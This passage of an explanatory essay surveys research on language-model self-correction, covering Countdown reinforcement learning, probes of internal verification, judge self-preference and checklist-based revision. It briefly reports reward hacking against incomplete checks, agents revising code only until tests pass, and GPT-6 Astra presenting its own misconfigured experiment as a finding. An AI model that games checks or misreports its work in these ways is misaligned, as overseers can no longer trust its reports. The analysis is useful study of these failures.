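If the program accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer has a weight of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it rejects all eight, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) The model therefore has to solve some puzzles before training can make it better at them.

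An incomplete check does more harm in training than in a correction loop, because training reinforces answers that pass the check without solving the problem. If the program tested only whether the answer equals the target, a model could earn the reward for a target of 32 by answering "32".

Training on maths problems works in much the same way, except that the program compares each answer with a stored one. Researchers call both kinds of reward "verifiable", but only the Countdown program can check an answer using the prompt alone.

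### Why one model improved and another stalled

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 training steps, with four answers per puzzle. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

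The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen checked and backtracked more as its score rose, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Larger models did not necessarily have these habits, since even Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

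To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models briefly on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance. When the example solutions instead contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

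Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This is plausible because a failed search can still contain many correct rejections, and the reward later favours searches that succeed. However, every set of examples with any of the habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't show how much checking would help without backtracking.

The habits could also come from maths text unrelated to Countdown. In a further test, Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten maths text from the web, chosen because it contained the four habits. It then improved about as much as Qwen. Training on similar text without the habits brought little improvement.

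Models can also learn to backtrack by imitation. On Countdown, *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) reports gains over ordinary fine-tuning of about 40% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and over 30% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Oddly, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. It calculated more accurately but kept missing the target.

Rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee that a model learns to check its work. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learned to stop reasoning almost at once. Given the numbers 261, 278, 194 and 229 and the target 406, one model wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 and gave the total as 406, when it is actually 504. Adding up the expression would have exposed the mistake, and subtracting 278 instead of 229 would have given the right answer.

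### How a trained model represents "this works"

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model internally recognises a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a required format. The model came to answer in a rigid style, trying one expression after another and marking each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number.

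Given 20, 14 and 40 with the target 28, the model rejected four expressions before finding 40 × 14 ÷ 20. In the first rejection, it calculated 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. It was still right to reject the expression because neither number is 28, but a similar miscalculation could make it reject a correct solution.

Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the model's internal activity just before the model wrote it. The probe was usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. Adding the direction found by the probe to the model's activity could change the verdict, causing the model to accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one.

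They then looked for the parts of the model that make the comparison. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier positions in the text. When the model reached a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. When the researchers disabled these heads on 300 puzzles that the model had solved, it almost always failed to accept its correct expressions and kept searching. Disabling just three of the heads had nearly the same effect.

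The untrained Qwen model also relied on the 33 heads when given worked examples, though less on those three. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing check. A larger general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. With similar heads disabled, it often marked a right answer as wrong and then corrected itself.

This mechanism suits Countdown because the prompt contains the number that a solution must equal. Lee and colleagues distinguish such checks from those that require general knowledge. They suspect that models represent the outcomes of both kinds of check similarly, but they did not test the second kind. They tested the general reasoning model on Countdown too, so the results don't show how that model checks other tasks.

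Recognising a finished solution is easier than knowing whether an unfinished search is going well. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a model with only 3 million parameters that was trained to imitate about a million written-out searches for solutions to six-number puzzles. Many of these searches included dead ends and backtracking. Early in a search, probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right. By the end, they ranked a successful search above a failed one about 94% of the time.

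But pushing the model's activity in the directions associated with success did not consistently improve its answers. This held even for directions the researchers had optimised to make correct answers more likely. So a model can contain information about its progress that is hard to use to improve its search.

Backtracking does not always mean that a model has found an error. In one of the published training examples, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The search calculates 6 × 75 = 450, then goes back and finds 10 × 50 − 75. It could also have reached the target from 450, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. A model that imitates such searches learns to abandon some positions from which it could reach the target.

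### First responses that already contain corrections

In the puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, the model made five attempts and four corrections before giving its final answer. Under the usual measure of self-correction, all of this is part of the initial response. If an experimenter then asked the model to review its answer, the model would have nothing to fix and the experimenter would record no gain, even though the model had reached the answer by checking its work.

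The repeated-sampling formula shows how large the hidden gain can be. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success and the model recognises every solution, making five attempts in one response raises its accuracy from 20% to 67%. Five more attempts in a second response would raise it to 89%. A comparison of the two responses would count only the 22-point gain between them, leaving out the 47 points that came from checking within the first.

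The errors that remain are also the ones the model tends to miss when it checks its work, such as a wrong sum that happens to match the target. So small gains from a second round, like those Lu and colleagues found for reasoning models, are weak evidence that such a model cannot check its work.

Counting phrases such as "let me check" doesn't measure how much checking contributes. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried expressions until one worked, without commenting on them. Lee and colleagues disabled the check, which gives more direct evidence of what it contributes. Even this test can't measure the gain exactly, because the model also uses the check to decide when to stop.

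Long reasoning can fail for other reasons. In an example from *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model searched without success for a way to make 275 from 37, 97, 3, 51, 3, 66, 38 and 3. It began by writing that it should use all the numbers. The published rules allow a player to leave some out, and 97 × 3 − 51 + 38 − 3 makes 275. Unless its prompt was stricter than those rules, the model had added a requirement and may have ruled out valid answers.

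### Scores on harder number puzzles

Reasoning models solve the Game of 24 far more often than GPT-4 did when it answered directly, but scores vary widely with the puzzles and the procedure. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (June 2025), Rahman and Mishra gave three reasoning models 25 easier puzzles and then 25 harder ones, and didn't let them run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the easier set and 65% of the harder one. OpenAI's o3 solved 85% and 22%, and DeepSeek R1 solved 62% and 32%.

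The models received each set of 25 puzzles in a single prompt, which may have lowered their scores. By contrast, *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 99.2% in a single run, using a method that has the model approach a problem from selected perspectives. The two experiments used different puzzles, so the results don't show that the method caused the difference.

By the earlier count of possible moves, adding a fifth number raises the maximum number of sequences from 3,888 to 233,280, while checking an answer takes only one more calculation. In *LLM-First Search* (2025), o3-mini solved between 53% and 71% of five-number Countdown puzzles, depending on which of three search procedures guided it. The test was so small that each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way.

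Small models built for the game show a similar drop. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports that five specialised models working together solved 95.9% of four-number puzzles. The best model in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) refines a draft of the whole answer, and it solved 44.4% of five-number puzzles. LLaMA-13B, an older language model fine-tuned on the same 500,000 examples, solved 7.4%.

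Katz and colleagues found that their Countdown puzzles were still very hard for planning methods built on language models, though such methods now do well on the Game of 24. Programs that the models wrote to solve the puzzles did much better, so a user who lets a model run code can avoid most of the difficulty. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does learned checking carry over?

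Chen and colleagues compared training models to solve maths problems with training them to check solutions. They trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve a set of problems and another copy only to judge its own solutions.

The second copy wrote solutions, and a program marked them against the answer key. The model then judged a selection of them, half right and half wrong, and received a reward for each correct verdict but never for solving a problem. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps. The table shows their average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and how often they correctly judged solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

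| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check | Checking: before training | Checking: trained to solve | Checking: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and gave shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer after training to check and 4,458 after training to solve.

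Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems does little for its self-checking. The results for the two smaller models support this, but training the largest model to solve problems improved its checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check solutions. The models in that test checked another model's solutions, so it doesn't directly measure self-checking. For the smallest model, Chen and colleagues also tracked judgements of its own answers during training and again found no improvement.

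Training the smallest model to check answers also made its verdicts more useful. Using the verdicts to help decide a vote among the model's own answers raised accuracy on three of four benchmarks and left it unchanged on the fourth. When the model had been trained to solve problems instead, using its verdicts this way lowered accuracy on two of the four. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised average solving scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points compared with training on solving alone.

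Training a model to check answers may help it solve some tasks more than others. A model often has to work through a maths problem again to judge an answer, so practice in checking is also practice in solving. Checking a Countdown expression takes a few arithmetic steps and gives little practice in finding one. Chen and colleagues tested only maths and leave open whether their results hold in areas such as planning.

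There is some evidence that skills learned on puzzles help with problems that have no quick check. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model scored 87.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, when its maths training data included exercises in checking puzzle positions and undoing moves, up from 82.3% without them. But the model also trained on maths, and school word problems need reasoning fairly similar to that in puzzles.

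Some earlier results are less encouraging. In Lu and colleagues' study, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The VerIF experiment used a benchmark that includes requirements programs can't test, and on it a model trained only against programs did much worse than one trained only against a model judge.

Models may not need a checker to learn to self-correct. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains models from example solutions, without a program that judges their answers. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to identify failed attempts and try others. The method also beat the alternatives on maths and poetry writing, but the models were trained on each task separately, so the poetry result is no evidence that learning to check arithmetic improves poetry.

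## Open-ended writing, where no check exists

An open-ended task, such as writing an essay or replying to a friend, has many acceptable answers and no agreed way to decide whether one is correct. Two experiments from 2023 seem to show self-correction working well on such tasks, which we would not expect if it works because answers are easy to check. Revision appeared to help GPT-4 more with creative writing than with the Game of 24, and Self-Refine's largest reported gain came from a task scored by a judge's preference between replies.

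### Four random sentences

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. A program could check the endings, but GPT-4 usually got those right. The hard part was coherence, which a program can't check.

For each of 100 sets of sentences, the model wrote a passage directly, after making a short plan, through a tree search and through a revision procedure. In the tree search, it wrote five plans, voted five times on the most promising, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. In the revision procedure, it reread its latest passage and rewrote it, up to five times, unless it judged the passage already "perfectly coherent". GPT-4 then scored the passages for coherence from 1 to 10.

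| Method | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.19 | 7.67 |
| Plan first | 6.93 | – |
| Tree search | 7.56 | 7.91 |

Revising a direct answer scored slightly higher than the tree search in writing, but in the Game of 24 the search solved far more puzzles than revision did. A weak first prompt probably doesn't explain the gain in writing, because that prompt already asked for a coherent passage.

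The scoring is a bigger problem. GPT-4 wrote each passage, decided when to stop revising it and marked the result. One can think of its score as

$$s = q + b + e,$$

where $q$ is the coherence that a careful reader would find, $b$ is the effect of anything GPT-4 systematically likes or overlooks, and $e$ is random variation from one scoring to the next. Yao and colleagues averaged five scores per passage, which had a typical spread of 0.56 points. Over 100 passages, this randomness would shift the average by only about 0.03 points. But averaging does nothing to $b$. A model that rewrites until it is satisfied may raise $q$, $b$ or both, and its own scores can't show which. The gain of 1.48 points could come from better writing or from writing that is more to GPT-4's taste.

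Some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the passage from tree search in 41 pairs and the one from planning first in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similar. GPT-4's scores therefore seem to reflect something that people also notice. But this comparison did not include the revised passages, so the evidence for revision comes only from GPT-4's scores of its own writing.

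### Replies, reviews and acronyms

In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the model writes the next reply in a conversation, scores it out of three on each of ten qualities, such as relevance and helpfulness, and then revises it up to three times. A judge model preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of cases and its first reply in 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues report this as a gain of 49.2 points, compared with 30 points when GPT-4 had to write sentences containing required words.

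The two gains are in different units. Coverage measures each answer separately, while the two preference figures come from a single comparison and add up to 100%. The preference figures show how often the judge preferred the revision, but not how much better it was. If every revision were very slightly better than the first reply, the revisions would win 100% to 0%, a "gain" of 100 points.

Madaan and colleagues also had people compare the replies in 100 conversations.

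| Model writing the replies | Model judge: revised / first | People: revised / first / equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% / 36.4% | 36% / 23% / 41% |
| ChatGPT | 59.9% / 40.1% | 48% / 18% / 50% |
| GPT-4 | 74.6% / 25.4% | 54% / 16% / 30% |

The human figures for ChatGPT add up to 116%, so at least one of them is wrong. For all three models, people preferred the revision more often than the first reply, though they often saw no difference. These preferences are better evidence than the creative-writing scores because they don't depend on a model's ratings.

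The first prompt was also stronger than in the experiment with thirty required words. It listed all ten qualities and gave three worked examples, so the model had the criteria for a good reply from the start. A judge's preference for its own style may not explain much either. The paper's main text names GPT-4 as the judge, but its appendix on dialogue names text-davinci-003, the older model that it calls GPT-3.5. If the appendix is right, the judge had not written the replies that won by the widest margin.

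Length is harder to rule out. Madaan and colleagues found the revised replies more engaging and interesting, but also "generally more elaborate". They say they judged the human preference tests themselves, without knowing which method had produced each reply, but they could often have guessed from its length. People may reasonably prefer a fuller reply, but a user who wanted one could have asked for it in the first prompt.

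A worked example from the prompts shows how extra material can count as improvement. In a conversation about hobbies, one speaker says they are interested in playing table tennis. The first reply, which calls it fun and sociable, gets 20 points out of 30 and loses marks for offering no information or suggestions. The improved reply, which recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube, meets more of the criteria. But it fits the conversation less well because it also asks whether the speaker has ever tried table tennis, which is odd when they have just brought it up as a hobby.

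The dialogue procedure chose only among the revisions, returning the one the model had scored highest, so it couldn't keep a first reply that was already good. Choosing by self-score also inflates the winning score. If three revisions are equally good and the model's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points above the average, although that revision is no better than the others. Neither this experiment nor the one on creative writing compares the model's own scores with readers' scores from round to round, so neither shows how much of any rise was real.

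In another Self-Refine task, the model had to turn a favourable review into a very negative one. People preferred the revised version in 75% of comparisons and the first version in 21%. They may prefer a later version just because it is more extreme. GPT-4 rewrote "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" by calling the food "atrocious", then "abysmal", then "revolting". It acknowledged that the first two versions were already very negative, but still asked for more negativity. In its comment on the third, it objected to the words "amazing" and "loved it", which came from the original review.

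How much the comments helped depended on the task. In sentiment reversal, revised versions won 43.2% of comparisons when the comments were specific, 31.2% when they were generic and none when there were no comments. In acronym invention, they won 56.4%, 54.0% and 48.0%, so most of the wins remained without comments. In dialogue, the model coped with wrong or generic comments about 60% of the time. Some of the benefit therefore came from rewriting, whether or not the model had found a fault. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the benefit, because people still preferred ChatGPT's revised output when they compared it with four fresh answers at once.

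Huang and colleagues, and Kamoi and colleagues in their survey, allow for results like these, suggesting that models may judge tone or harmfulness better than reasoning. This is plausible because rudeness shows in the wording of a reply, while a wrong step in a calculation can look right until someone redoes it. If so, a model can sometimes correct itself without a formal check, provided the fault is visible in the wording. It can still revise too much, as Claude Haiku did in Codenames.

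### Judges that like what models write

A model that favours its own writing may approve a draft that needs work and overrate the revision. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes an early way of measuring this preference. A model scored summaries of the same article, including its own, from one to five. If GPT-4 gave 2 to a summary by Claude 2 and 3 to its own, the normalised score for Claude's summary was 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. This score alone doesn't establish bias, since GPT-4's summary may have been better.

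The preference extends beyond a model's own text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products, academic papers and films described by either people or language models, and the models tended to choose those described by models. Using a judge from a different developer may therefore remove only part of the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

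Self-preference could be especially harmful on work that models don't yet do well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that preferred its own output to a better human version of such work would be unlikely to revise towards the human version.

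Models can still write useful criticism of open-ended work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper about feedback on unpublished research papers. Former journal editors and an AI judge each preferred the models' reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. Since the editors agreed, the AI judge's taste can't fully explain the result. However, the models were reviewing other people's papers, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models notice mistakes more readily in other people's text than in their own. The preference for the models' reviews also doesn't show that following their advice would improve a paper.

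### Revision with and without a checklist

Researchers can measure revision with a checklist instead of asking a judge which version they prefer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems, including essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam as well as problems in maths and science. Each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether a law essay applies a particular rule.

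A checklist gives an essay question the same form as a verifiable task with several requirements. But a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an essay meets each requirement, and the question need not mention the requirements. For most problems, models drew up the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected the checklist. Feedback based on such a list is therefore a form of oracle feedback.

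Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 34 models, each of which wrote a first answer and could revise it up to four times. In the unaided version, the model received no feedback and chose when to stop. In the guided version, it received a list of the checklist items it had failed after each draft. The researchers also showed two of the models the full checklist when they revised, without marking the failed items. The table gives the share of problems on which the answer met every item.

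| Model | First answer | Revised unaided | Revised with the checklist | Revised with failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | – | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | – | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | – | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | – | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | – | 30.1% |

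No model gained more than 2.6 points unaided, and many lost a little. On average, models stopped revising around the third or fourth draft, though most of their answers still failed at least one item. In Stav and colleagues' experiment, a single unaided revision added 3 to 30 points on satisfiability puzzles. The models and scoring differ, but the gap in gains supports the view that results on verifiable tasks overstate how much self-correction can help elsewhere.

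The all-or-nothing scoring makes the first answers look worse than they are. A model with an 89% chance of meeting each of ten independent items would meet all ten only 31% of the time. The scoring can also hide changes between drafts. DeepSeek-R1's share of perfect answers rose slightly from its first draft to its third, from 8.1% to 8.6%, but a breakdown of its results, apparently by individual item, implies that the share of items it met fell from 45% to 33%. After the first draft, it also wrote about 70% less reasoning and made far fewer attempts to check or correct itself.

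Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The results with the full checklist support this. Gemini closed about 70% of the gap between unaided and guided revision when it saw the list, and Llama 3.1 70B closed 67%, even though both models still had to find their own omissions.

However, some apparent failures to find a fault may be failures to guess what the marker wanted. A model can't learn that the list requires a particular point by rereading a sound essay. As in the experiment with thirty required words, the models saw the full requirements only after their first draft. A user who had such a list could put it in the first prompt, and the results don't show how much revision would add after that.

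The results also don't divide neatly between essays and problems with a single answer. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided on the law questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while most models changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points in science and maths. With about 140 law questions, those gains are roughly 11 and 7 extra essays, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, doing well in maths and poorly in law. Still, the two gains fit the suggestion that models can detect some faults in prose more easily than errors in reasoning. The maths problems offer no special advantage, because only the marker has the stored answers.

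Users often give guidance in their own words. According to Lee, Kim and colleagues, about 10% of 159,134 requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked for a revision. Some users say exactly what they want changed, while others just ask for something better. The results with guidance suggest that models handle specific requests much more reliably.

### What a checklist leaves unchecked

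In one test, giving models feedback on some points of a checklist did little to help them with the rest when they revised their answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave models feedback on half of the items that belonged to a good answer to a question and hid the other half. The models dealt well with the items in the feedback but still struggled with the hidden ones.

The guided scores of over 90% also need some caution. GPT-4.1 decided both which items an answer had failed and whether the revision met them. If it misread an essay, the writing model received a false correction and could earn credit for following it. The lists also contain some mistakes. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items from 100 problems and judged 821 appropriate. The other 33 could affect up to a third of those problems, and revising an answer to satisfy a bad item may make the answer worse.

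Another risk is that easily counted features can increase without improving the result. For code readability, Madaan and colleagues measured the share of variables with meaningful names, the number of comments per line and the number of separate functions. The model edited existing contest programs rather than its own output, so this was not self-correction. When its feedback was generated with some randomness, it scored 0.70 for variable names, compared with 0.65 for human editors, and wrote slightly more code comments than they did. But a useless comment raises the count as much as a helpful one, and splitting a short program into many functions can make it harder to follow.

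Even tests written by experts can miss much of what makes work acceptable. *Research Update* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked on real software issues. Its code passed the project maintainers' tests in 38% of cases (±19 points). METR reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, found that none was ready to merge, and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one ready. An agent that revised its code until the tests passed could still leave that work undone.

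Rubrics, marking schemes with separate criteria, can cover more of the task if the people who need the work write them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

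In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An error like that can ruin an experiment that satisfies most of a rubric, and a model that takes it for a discovery has no reason to correct it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate well, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. A rubric can include "not cluttered" as a criterion, but someone still has to judge whether the chart meets it.
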